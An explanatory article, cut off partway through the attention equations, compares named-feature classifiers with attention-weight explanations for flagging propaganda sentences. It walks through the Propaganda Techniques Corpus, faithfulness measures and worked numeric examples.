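# Explaining why a text classifier flagged a sentence: named features compared with attention weights

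## What flagging a sentence and explaining the flag involve

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, propaganda or ordinary reporting. In propaganda detection, the classifier flags sentences in a news article that use rhetorical devices to sway the reader, such as emotive wording or a false choice between two options. A flag alone gives people little reason to believe it, so researchers also try to show why the classifier raised it. Some build the classifier on named, measurable cues, such as a sentence's emotional tone or its position in the article, and then report which cues influenced the decision. Others use a neural network and display its attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text.

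Suppose a news article laments "how stupid and petty things have become in Washington", and a classifier flags the sentence. A reader may ask whether it is propaganda, which technique it uses, where in the text the technique appears, and why. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset with one kind of label for each of these questions. The first three are easy to answer here. The sentence is propaganda, and its technique is loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional force, in this case "stupid" and "petty". "Why" is harder because it can mean two things. The reader may want to know why the sentence deserves the label, which a person who has never seen the classifier can explain. Or the reader may want to know why this classifier produced this output, which depends on how the program works internally and may have little to do with rhetoric.

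### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

The Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC) is a standard source of human labels for whether a sentence contains propaganda, which technique it uses and where the technique appears. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the corpus, a joint effort of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, MIT, the University of Bologna and the annotation company A Data Pro. Earlier datasets had mostly labelled whole outlets, so every article from a propagandistic site counted as propaganda, even though such sites also run ordinary news.

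Of the corpus's 451 articles, 372 come from 13 outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check lists as propagandistic, and one outlet, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133. A classifier trained on the corpus could therefore learn the favourite subjects of a few websites along with their rhetoric.

Six professionals annotated the articles. The builders had tried crowd workers first and found that the average person does not see propaganda in a text they agree with. The annotators looked for 18 techniques, among them name calling, appeal to fear, flag-waving and whataboutism, all of which a reader can spot without looking anything up. For each case they marked a span, the shortest stretch of words that contains the technique. Two annotators went through each article separately and then met with a third person, a consolidator, to settle the final annotations.

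Working alone, the annotators agreed poorly. On gamma, an agreement score where 1 is perfect, the two pairs of annotators reached 0.30 and 0.34 on the position of the spans, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. The drop is small, so annotators seldom disagreed about which technique a phrase used. More often, one of them had missed it. The final version kept 53% of the cases that only one annotator had spotted, and each annotator's own marks scored between 0.42 and 0.76 for agreement with that version. A classifier that disagrees with the corpus is therefore not always wrong, since careful human readers disagree with it too.

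The final version contains 7,485 marked cases. About half are loaded language (2,547) or name calling (1,294), while 15 are straw man, which means refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view. For a later competition, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020, *SemEval-2020 Task 11*) extended the collection to 536 articles and cut the list to 14 categories, mostly by merging the rare techniques.

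A span averages 47 characters and a sentence about 112, so classifying sentences requires converting the span labels. Under the usual rule, given by Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019) in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, one marked span makes the whole sentence propaganda. The builders counted 21,230 sentences. Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles*, split the text again and got 20,111. They also kept only one technique per sentence, whichever came first, and broke ties at random. In one article, the annotators marked "not looking as though Trump killed his grandma" as exaggeration and, inside it, "killed his grandma" as loaded language, but the one-technique rule keeps only the exaggeration.

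### Precision, recall and F1

Take 100 sentences, 25 of which the annotators marked as propaganda. A classifier flags 20 sentences and is right about 15 of them. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15/20 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 15/25 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. Accuracy would be a poor guide because propaganda is the minority class. A program that never flags anything would classify 75 of these 100 sentences correctly, but its F1 would be zero.

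On the test articles of the PTC corpus, flagging every sentence gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 23.9% and an F1 of 38.6 out of 100. BERT, a neural network, got a recall of 53.2%, a precision of 63.2% and an F1 of 57.7.

Scoring where a technique appears takes an extra step because a span can be partly right. If the annotators marked "stupid" and the classifier marks "stupid and" under the same technique, six of its ten characters are correct, so precision is 0.6 and recall is 1. BERT's F1 was 37.9 for finding spans and 21.4 when it also had to name the technique.

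### Two kinds of classifier

A feature-based classifier works only with numbers, called features, and not with the sentence itself. Other software produces these numbers by measuring properties of the sentence that people can describe in words. Yu and colleagues' features include the sentence's sentiment, its similarity to the headline and its position in the article. Training then finds a way of combining the numbers that separates propaganda from the rest.

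A neural network starts from the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) describe the usual steps in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. The network replaces each word with a word vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which training has adjusted so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Further layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so "petty" in "petty cash" ends up with different numbers from "petty" in "stupid and petty". The network then combines the vectors into one summary of the sentence, and a last layer turns it into a probability for each label.

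BERT is a network of this kind, and its smaller version has about 110 million adjustable numbers. Google researchers trained it on a large amount of unlabelled text, which gave it a general command of English. Fine-tuning adds a new last layer and trains the network further on labelled examples, here sentences from the PTC corpus. No part of the network obviously corresponds to "sentiment" or "position", so its flags need a separate explanation.

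### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for praising explanations without saying in what respect they are good. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish both from usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps people do a task better.

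The three can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that the classifier has learned a crude rule that gives nearly any sentence mentioning Washington a high propaganda score. It flags the sentence about "stupid and petty" things, and an editor has to decide whether the wording needs to change.

Suppose the display highlights "Washington", a word the classifier relied on. This explanation is faithful but unconvincing, and it does not help the editor judge the wording. It would greatly help a developer looking for faults in the classifier, so usefulness depends on the task. Highlighting "stupid and petty" looks right, but the classifier did not rely on those words. The editor had already noticed them, so the highlight does not improve their decision, and it may lead them to trust the classifier to recognise insults, which it cannot do.

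An explanation can be useful even if what it highlights doesn't look like a reason and had nothing to do with the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. In a variation on this, the display highlights the first word of the sentence when the flag is right and the full stop when it is wrong. An editor who notices the pattern will overrule more of the bad flags.

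Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge wrongly takes for the program's actual grounds. They also argue against testing faithfulness by asking people, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the classifier and would not need the explanation. Likewise, a good match between a classifier's highlights and the annotators' spans in the PTC corpus shows only that the highlights are plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and they would rather grade explanations by how faithful they are than call each one faithful or not.

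### Testing faithfulness by deleting words

If people cannot judge faithfulness, the test has to run on the classifier itself. The common approach is to delete words and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label, proposed two measures that have since become standard:

comprehensiveness = p(label | text) − p(label | text without the highlighted words)

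sufficiency = p(label | text) − p(label | highlighted words only)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the classifier relied on should lower p. Its sufficiency should be low, despite the name, because p should barely change when only the highlighted words remain. Either measure is negative if p rises after the deletion.

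With made-up but reasonable numbers for the Washington classifier, the two highlights score as follows.

| Highlight | Full text | Without the highlight | Highlight only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Washington" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "stupid and petty" | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Both measures pick out "Washington", the highlight that no reader would have believed.

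Attention weights score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by score, delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in separate runs, and average the results. They do the same with randomly scored words for comparison, because every explanation would look comprehensive if the classifier's output changed sharply whenever any word was removed.

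Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank explanations differently. Suppose a better classifier responds to insults, and one insult is enough for a flag. Deleting "stupid" lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because "petty" is still there, and keeping only "stupid" gives 0.86. Highlighting "stupid" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.04. The classifier also treats "in Washington" as a hint that the topic is politics. Deleting that phrase lowers the probability to 0.70, and keeping only that phrase gives 0.15, so its comprehensiveness is 0.20 and its sufficiency is 0.75. "In Washington" scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, while "stupid" scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better.

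Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible in general, and that a third common measure can contradict both. They argue that none of the measures is faulty, but that "accurately reflects the classifier" doesn't specify what a highlight means, so whoever picks a measure has to justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation. This seems right for propaganda flags, because a reader who wants one good reason cares about sufficiency, while an auditor who wants all the grounds cares about comprehensiveness.

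A more basic objection is that deletion can leave text unlike anything the classifier was trained on. "How things have become in Washington" is just about English, but the single word "Washington" is not a sentence, and a classifier trained on whole sentences has seen nothing like it. Its output may shift because the input is strange, not because the missing words mattered. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) concede that, for one particular trained classifier, the deletion certainly caused the change. But they argue that because training did not cover fragments, the classifier's response to them depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. The score is therefore misleading to the extent that people take it as evidence of what the classifier learned from its data.

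How the words are removed also matters. In tests by Hase and colleagues, deleting words usually disturbed BERT-type classifiers more than replacing them with a neutral placeholder or blocking the network from attending to them. For this reason, *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages over all three methods. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies the original measures to hate speech detection along with a gentler variant, which blanks out part of each word's vector according to the word's importance score instead of deleting whole words.

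Hase and colleagues prefer to change the training. Alongside each normal example, they give the classifier a copy with the same label and most of the words removed, so that fragments are no longer new to it. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and changed the scores considerably. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best highlights found by a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points (out of 100) with ordinary training and 31.6 with the new kind. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to how unfamiliar fragments are to an ordinarily trained classifier, which makes it easier to find deletions that push the probability to an extreme. Their remedy requires retraining the classifier, though, and the retrained classifier is not the one that flagged the sentence.

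## The case for naming the cues: classifiers built on features

Researchers need deletion tests because they cannot see how a neural network reached its output. If they instead built a classifier whose steps people can follow, they would have nothing to explain afterwards. Rudin (2018) makes the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which deals mainly with courts and hospitals. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well.

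Rudin mainly criticizes explanations added afterwards, which often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. In practice it gets some cases wrong, and the user does not know which. Even matching every output would not show that it explains the original correctly, because two models can reach the same output in different ways. Rudin's example is a program that uses age and criminal record to forecast whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both correlate with race, so an explanation model could reproduce the forecasts fairly well with a rule about race, although the program never uses race.

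This argument only partly applies to highlighted words, which are not meant to imitate the whole classifier. Rudin's separate objection to highlights comes from image recognition. For one photo of a dog, the attention map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The map shows which part of the picture the network used, but not what the network did with it. Likewise, a highlight on "Washington" could accompany a propaganda flag or the harmless label "political news".

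### What a highlighted word leaves out

Highlighting a predictive word doesn't always explain why a classifier flagged a text. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a simple classifier on 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews of Chicago hotels. "Chicago" was one of the words that most strongly indicated a deceptive review. A reader who sees that word highlighted learns nothing about deception, and may invent a wrong reason or stop trusting the classifier. Qu and colleagues suspect that fake reviews tend to give a hotel's full name, including the city, as an advertisement would.

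Qu and colleagues gave language models 30 such words, asked what patterns might lie behind them, and ended up with nine. Genuine reviews, for instance, mention concrete landmarks ("street", "river", "Michigan"), while deceptive ones mention family members to make a story plausible ("husband", "vacation"). They then turned each pattern into a feature by measuring the probability a language model assigned to the review when prompted for a review with that pattern. When trained on Chicago reviews, a classifier using these features did better on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles than one using single words. That makes sense, since someone faking a review of a Houston hotel has no reason to write "Chicago".

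The word-based classifier in this experiment was readable in Rudin's sense because it gave every word one visible weight. Its explanations were still poor, so visible weights are not enough if the inputs mean little to people.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) limits the complaint about highlights to certain tasks. Highlighting works when each class has its own recognisable words, as in telling positive from negative opinions. It works badly for fake reviews, because honest and dishonest reviewers share a vocabulary and the judgement depends on things like tone and coherence. Propaganda includes both situations. Loaded language and name calling, about half of the marked cases in the PTC corpus, depend on particular words, so a reader who sees "stupid and petty" highlighted knows most of what there is to know. But no single word makes an argument a straw man,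 and to recognise one the reader has to know what the opponent really said.

Yu and colleagues cite research on confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and resist information that doesn't. A reader who agrees with an article will probably reject an unexplained flag on it, even a correct one. So Yu and colleagues want to show several named dimensions of each sentence that the reader can check against the article, such as how emotional the sentence is and whether it agrees with the headline. Yu and colleagues did not test whether this changes anybody's mind.

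Named features also make it easier to compare texts. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that word-level explanations provide no stable vocabulary for comparing persuasive language across datasets and subjects. If the highlighted words are "stupid" and "petty" in one article and "invasion" and "flood" in another, a researcher cannot say much about how the two differ. With named features, the researcher can say that the first insults people and the second frightens them.

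A list of features also shows what a classifier ignores. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to forecast reoffending. It doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Yu and colleagues' list has no feature for whether a statement is true or whether it is in quotation marks. An editor who knows the list can be sceptical when the classifier flags a sentence that only quotes a politician's insult.

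### From a sentence to 44 numbers

Suppose a 40-sentence article has the headline "Council cuts school safety budget", and its fourth sentence is "How long will these cowards ignore our children?" Yu and colleagues' program would turn this sentence into six groups of features.

The first feature is relative position, i/n, where i is the sentence's place in the article and n is the number of sentences. Here it is 4/40 = 0.10. Yu and colleagues included position because people read less than half of a typical online article and often stop after the first few sentences or even the title, so a writer who wants to sway readers should do it early. They report that 31.07% of the articles in the PTC corpus use a propaganda technique in the title, 65% in the first three sentences and 77.5% in the first five.

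Those percentages are close to what an even spread would give. In the part of the corpus that Yu and colleagues analysed, 4,584 of 16,137 sentences (28.4%) contain propaganda. If propaganda fell on sentences at random, 28.4% of titles would contain it. The chance of at least one case would be 1 − 0.716³ = 63% in the first three sentences and 1 − 0.716⁵ = 81% in the first five. The random figures are somewhat too high as a benchmark because real propaganda clusters in some articles more than others. It may therefore still be mildly concentrated at the start, though the counts alone don't establish that.

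The next feature is similarity to the headline. A headline usually contains the topic and often the author's view of it, so Yu and colleagues expected propaganda to stay close to it. They use Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and compare the headline's vector with the sentence's vector by their cosine:

similarity = φ(headline) · φ(sentence) / (|φ(headline)| |φ(sentence)|)

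φ(x) is the vector for x. The dot product on top multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products, and the division removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. The sentence about the cowards might get 0.45, because it concerns the same dispute as the headline but shares no important word with it.

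Similarity does not distinguish agreement from disagreement, so a stance feature does. A BERT classifier, fine-tuned on data from the Fake News Challenge competition, estimates whether the sentence agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses the same topic without taking a side, or is unrelated to it. Yu and colleagues add a fifth class, "related", which combines agree, disagree and discuss. They use a yes/no label and a probability for each class, ten numbers in total.

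Then a parser, a program that analyses grammar, looks for 27 kinds of clause and phrase. They include direct questions, noun phrases, adjective phrases and sentence fragments, plus a label for anything the parser cannot identify. Yu and colleagues expected some techniques to have a typical grammatical form. Their examples are doubt, which questions someone's credibility, and the black-and-white fallacy, which presents two options as the only ones. Many expressions of doubt are direct questions, such as "How long will these cowards ignore our children?"

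Four of the features measure sentiment. An analyser designed for social media posts rates how positive, neutral and negative the sentence is, and combines these ratings into one overall score. These features are included because propaganda often appeals to emotion, and loaded language does so by definition.

The last number is the whole article's score from Proppy, an earlier propaganda classifier that looks at style and vocabulary. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a sentence is more likely to contain propaganda if the article around it looks like propaganda. But every sentence in an article gets the same score, so the score cannot distinguish one sentence from its neighbours. Proppy also learned from labels for whole outlets, so its score is a weak reason for flagging one sentence.

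All this adds up to 44 numbers. A support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel turns them into a decision. The SVM keeps a selection of training sentences, called support vectors, and compares each new sentence with them:

score(x) = b + Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²)

Here x is the new sentence's list of features and xⱼ is the list for the j-th support vector, a training sentence with label yⱼ, which is +1 if the sentence is propaganda and −1 if it isn't. Training sets the weights αⱼ and the constant b. The exponential is 1 when the two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The classifier flags the new sentence if the score is above zero, which in effect means that its features are closer to those of known propaganda than to those of ordinary sentences.

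This formula has no weight for negative sentiment. The effect of a higher sentiment score depends on the other 43 numbers and on which support vectors lie nearby. Yu and colleagues tried γ = 0.001 and γ = 0.0001. At such small values, similarity falls off slowly with distance, so a great many training sentences can influence each decision. By Rudin's standard this classifier is only half readable, because people can understand its inputs but cannot see from the model how it reaches a decision.

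### Linking features to techniques

To connect the features with the 18 techniques, Yu and colleagues measured how strongly the two go together in the annotated sentences. They first standardised each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that features on different scales become comparable. For each feature f and each technique T they then computed the covariance:

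cov(f, T) = p(1 − p)(E[f | T = 1] − E[f | T = 0])

T is 1 for sentences that use the technique and 0 for all others, and p is the share of sentences that use it. E[f | T = 1] is the feature's average value in sentences that use the technique, and E[f | T = 0] is its average in the rest. The formula above follows from the definition cov(f, T) = E[fT] − E[f]E[T] by substituting for each term and simplifying. Because T is 0 or 1, E[fT] = p·E[f | T = 1] and E[T] = p. E[f] is the weighted average p·E[f | T = 1] + (1 − p)·E[f | T = 0].

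Take 1,000 invented sentences, 80 of which use loaded language, so p = 0.08. Suppose the standardised score for negative sentiment averages 0.69 in those 80 sentences and −0.06 in the other 920. Then

cov = 0.08 × 0.92 × (0.69 − (−0.06)) = 0.0736 × 0.75 = 0.055

The covariance would be zero if the two averages were equal, and negative if sentences with loaded language were less negative than the rest.

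Yu and colleagues charted the absolute value for every pair of feature and technique, leaving out values below 0.001. Both positive and negative sentiment are strongly associated with loaded language, and doubt is associated with certain kinds of clause and phrase. Position has some association with more than half of the techniques. Similarity to the headline and stance towards it are both related to whether a sentence is propaganda at all. "Related" and "unrelated" have identical values because every sentence is exactly one of the two.

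Yu and colleagues predicted the links with sentiment and syntax, which counts in favour of the method. The chart is less useful for writing explanations, because absolute values hide the direction of each link. A link between position and a technique could mean that the technique comes early or late. Writing "this is near the top, where name calling is common" requires knowing the sign.

The fixed cutoff of 0.001 is a bigger problem, because p(1 − p) is tiny for rare techniques. The whole corpus has 15 straw man cases, so p is at most about 0.0009 in the 16,137 sentences. A feature would have to differ by more than one standard deviation between straw man sentences and the rest to appear in the chart. For a technique found in 8% of sentences, a difference of 0.014 standard deviations is enough, and with this much data chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.03. So the chart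 can miss real links for rare techniques and include accidental ones for common techniques. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviation of T, which is √(p(1 − p)), would reduce the imbalance and give the correlation, which is 0.20 in the invented example.

The covariances describe the annotators' labels, and whether the SVM relies on the same links is a separate question.

### A score that readers can add up

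The simplest readable classifier gives each feature one fixed weight and adds up the results:

z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … = b + Σ w·f

Logistic regression, the usual version, converts the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and flags the sentence if the probability is above 0.5, which is the same as z being above zero. Each product w·f is that feature's contribution to z, and the contributions plus b fully determine the decision.

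Here is the sentence about the cowards again, with five of the features on their original scales. The weights, averages and feature values are invented, and b is −2.80.

| Feature | Value | Average sentence | Weight w | Contribution w·f | Contribution compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.20 | +0.90 |
| Direct question (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.57 |
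| Similarity to headline | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Relative position | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.8 | −0.08 | +0.32 |
| Article's propaganda score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.90 | +0.15 |

The contributions add up to 3.52, so z = −2.80 + 3.52 = 0.72. The probability is 0.67, and the classifier flags the sentence.

Turning the table into an explanation takes some care. By the plain contributions, position counted slightly against the flag (−0.08) and the article's score counted as much as similarity to the headline. But the weight for position is negative, which means that early sentences score higher than late ones, and this sentence is early. The plain product hides that because it compares the sentence with one at position zero, which doesn't exist. Comparing it with an average sentence, by computing w × (value − average), gives the last column. There position raises the score by 0.32, and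 the article's score hardly matters, because this article is close to average. An average sentence would get z = −1.62 and a probability of 0.17, and the five differences add up to 2.34, exactly the distance from −1.62 to 0.72. A one-line explanation for the reader could be:

*Flagged as likely propaganda: much more negative than most sentences, and phrased as a question.*

The reader can check both parts by looking at the sentence. An editor can also work out what a change would do. If a rewrite reduced negative sentiment to the average and kept the other features the same, z would fall by 0.90, to −0.18, and the classifier would no longer flag the sentence.

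Standardised features have averages of zero, so their plain contributions need no correction. SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, gives the same numbers as the last column for a linear model if it treats the features as independent. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, trained a logistic regression on 17 linguistic features to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used SHAP to break down each decision. Much like Rudin, they chose a transparent model because an explanation added to an opaque network is an approximation, and nobody can check independently how good it is.

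Few people want to read 44 rows, so a display would show only the two or three largest contributions, which makes the explanation incomplete. Rudin would rather shorten the model. She mentions the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, and favours scoring systems like those doctors use, with a handful of yes/no items worth whole points. One of her examples, produced by a learning algorithm, forecasts rearrest within three years from five such items. Two or more prior arrests add a point, for example, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50% and a total of 2 means 73.1%. Logistic regression gives these same probabilities with b = −1 and the points as weights, so a judge could do the calculation by hand.

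Weights are also harder to interpret when features overlap. If negative sentiment and insults nearly always occur together, training can split the weight between them in many ways without changing the predictions much, so a small weight on one doesn't show that it is unimportant. Gong and colleagues checked their linear models for this by measuring how much the features overlap, and by removing one feature or group at a time and refitting.

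Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, but makes the claim mainly for data that already consists of meaningful features, such as ages and arrest counts. A news article has no such ready-made features, so someone has to decide what to measure in it and build the tools to do so. This is most of the difficulty with text, and Rudin acknowledges that it takes time and expertise.

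### Better features, and who measures them

Sentiment and position are crude measures of rhetoric. In *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features*, Hamilton, Longo and Božić (2024) wanted features that a scholar of rhetoric would recognise, so they took 22 from Jeanne Fahnestock's handbook *Rhetorical Style*. Six concern word choice and 16 concern sentence structure. Each has between 3 and 14 possible values, called properties. The feature "tropes", for example, includes metaphor, irony, hyperbole, euphemism and ten others, and "mood" separates plain statements from questions, commands, exclamations and wishes. They hypothesise that propaganda techniques break down into such elements. If so, a classifier could explain a flag by reporting, for example, that the sentence combines hyperbole with a command. They had not yet tested whether the features help to detect propaganda.

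After a trial with a spreadsheet, Hamilton and colleagues estimated that labelling the features in 1,000 sentences would take a year of full-time work. They built a web tool, RhetAnn, which shows the definitions next to each sentence along with a suggestion from GPT-4. Three annotators with a background in linguistics then labelled 350 sentences from the PTC corpus. They often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.10 for the historical origin of the words to 0.52 for phrases built on nouns, and was 0.22 for tropes.

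Hamilton and colleagues estimated that labeling the whole corpus, about 20,000 sentences, would cost $90,000 with human annotators, $20,000 with GPT-4 and $2,000 with a fine-tuned version of the cheaper GPT-3.5. To compare quality, they took, for each feature, up to 30 sentences on which all three annotators had agreed, and worked out the correct labels themselves. The annotators were right 83% of the time, GPT-4 56%, and GPT-3.5 11% with the original instructions. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on yes/no questions about one property at a time, using the annotators' majority vote as the answer, and it reached 53%. Fine-tuning on much smaller sets with cleaner answers gave worse results. In many of the errors, the models mixed up two definitions, stretched a definition beyond the one in the instructions, or named a property when none applied.

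With labels like these, an explanation would name the wrong device almost half the time. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, so the 53% is a poor guide to what they can do now. The disagreement among the linguists is a more lasting problem for named cues. If three trained people cannot agree on whether a sentence contains a trope, an ordinary reader cannot easily check that cue either.

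Word lists avoid the disagreement by fixing the measurement in advance. Gong and colleagues' Persuasion Index measures 55 features under 15 headings, including evidence, politeness, urgency and propaganda. A language model helped extend the lists, but the finished program uses only fixed lists and rules, so the same text always gets the same score and a user can trace every score to particular words or patterns. Most scores follow the formula 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches per 100 words give a score of 0.63, and about eight bring it close to 1.

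Gong and colleagues designed the formula for whole arguments. On a single sentence the score is nearly a yes/no answer, because one match in 12 words is 8.3 per 100 words, which already gives 0.98. The lists also capture only how a text is presented, so a false statistic counts as evidence just as a true one does. Gong and colleagues warn that their scores don't measure truth.

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, let a language model write the features as well. The model first proposes ten yes/no features for the task and marks which ones apply to each text, and a logistic regression learns their weights. After each round, the system shows the model which texts the classifier got wrong, how often each feature applies in each class, and how accuracy changes without it. The model keeps the useful features and replaces the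 others. On a task about emotions in online comments, it replaced "Presence of exclamation marks" with "Presence of concrete threat or aggressive action framing". Butler and colleagues did not work on propaganda, but the new feature would work well for detecting appeal to fear.

The approach produces features that ordinary people can understand, with a visible weight for each. Its weak point is the step where the model decides whether a feature applies. Butler and colleagues note that a mistake there goes straight into the classifier's input. The reader can see that the threat feature was on and how much it counted, and can check the feature against the sentence, but cannot see why the model switched it on. Yu and colleagues' stance and similarity features have the same weakness, since neural networks compute them.

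Other researchers put named features inside or beside a neural network. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a language model with an extra layer that scores each of a list of named concepts, followed by a linear layer that predicts the class from those scores. A correction to the concept layer's training data sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. This removes some errors, but it may also teach the layer to score the class instead of the concept.

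In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) combine 300 unnamed features from word vectors with 35 named features: the article's genre, its topic, and how often each of 23 persuasion techniques occurs. The named features have some support from human judgement. In an earlier study that Faye and colleagues summarise, annotators called 70% of the propaganda articles subjective, compared with 20% of the mainstream ones. Still, a reader can name only some of the inputs to the combined classifier's decision.

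### Technique labels beside the sentence

A display for readers could also show only the technique and leave out the features, as in *Explainable propaganda detection* (Nakov, Da San Martino and Yu, 2025), a US patent filed in June 2022 and granted in February 2025. The software reads the headline and the opening sentences, since many people stop there, and computes the same kinds of features as Yu and colleagues' classifier. It then combines the covariance scores for each technique and gives each sentence one label, or "none" if no technique reaches a threshold. When several techniques reach it, the software may choose the one with the highest score, the one that occurs first in the sentence, or one given priority. Users can switch on a fact check, which labels false statements as "false" and skips the other techniques for those sentences.

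*Explainable propaganda detection* shows a sample screen with an invented article about an ambassador. The headline contains the word "treachery" and has the label "loaded". A sentence calling the ambassador pompous has the label "name calling", although the inventors write that it might also count as flag-waving.

The patent doesn't specify how a covariance, which describes a whole dataset, becomes a score for one sentence. One natural reading is that the software multiplies each covariance by the sentence's value for that feature and adds up the products. This would give a linear score with covariances as weights, and the display could list each feature's contribution, as in the table above, but the sample screen doesn't. A reader who sees "name calling" next to "pompous" can judge whether the label fits, which a bare flag wouldn't allow. But the reader cannot tell whether sentiment, syntax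 or the article's overall score produced the label, or whether flag-waving scored higher and a priority rule overrode it.

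## The case for attention weights as explanations

Choosing and measuring named features is slow and expensive, and a neural network with attention doesn't need them. It learns from labelled texts and computes a weight for every word or sentence as it makes each prediction. Software can then colour the text by weight, so an editor checking a flagged 40-sentence article knows where to look first.

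Attention weights also take no extra computation, because the classifier already produces them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, added attention mainly to classify better, and called the resulting pictures a "convenient side-effect". LIME, a popular alternative, makes many altered copies of the text, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple model to the results. Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, needed explanations for a customer-service chatbot that hands failing conversations to a human agent. The customer has to wait while the agent works out what went wrong, and LIME would make the wait longer, whereas the attention weights are already available when the chatbot hands over the conversation.

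Attention weights come from the classifier itself, so they avoid Rudin's objection to explaining one model with a second model that imitates it. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes attention as "an interpretable model-internal signal", though it also says that the weights do not directly determine the output. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), early researchers found the patterns so intuitive that they treated them as direct explanations, an assumption critics have disputed since 2019.

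### From scores to weights

A recurrent network goes through a text in order and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, describe the usual classifier of this kind. For the word at position t, it looks up the word vector e and computes the hidden state h:

hₜ = rnn(eₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Most versions also run a pass from the end of the text to the beginning and join the two results, so every hidden state carries information about the words on both sides. Attention then turns the hidden states into one summary. In Yang and colleagues' version the steps are:

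uₜ = tanh(W hₜ + b)

scoreₜ = uₜ · c

αₜ = exp(scoreₜ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

s = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

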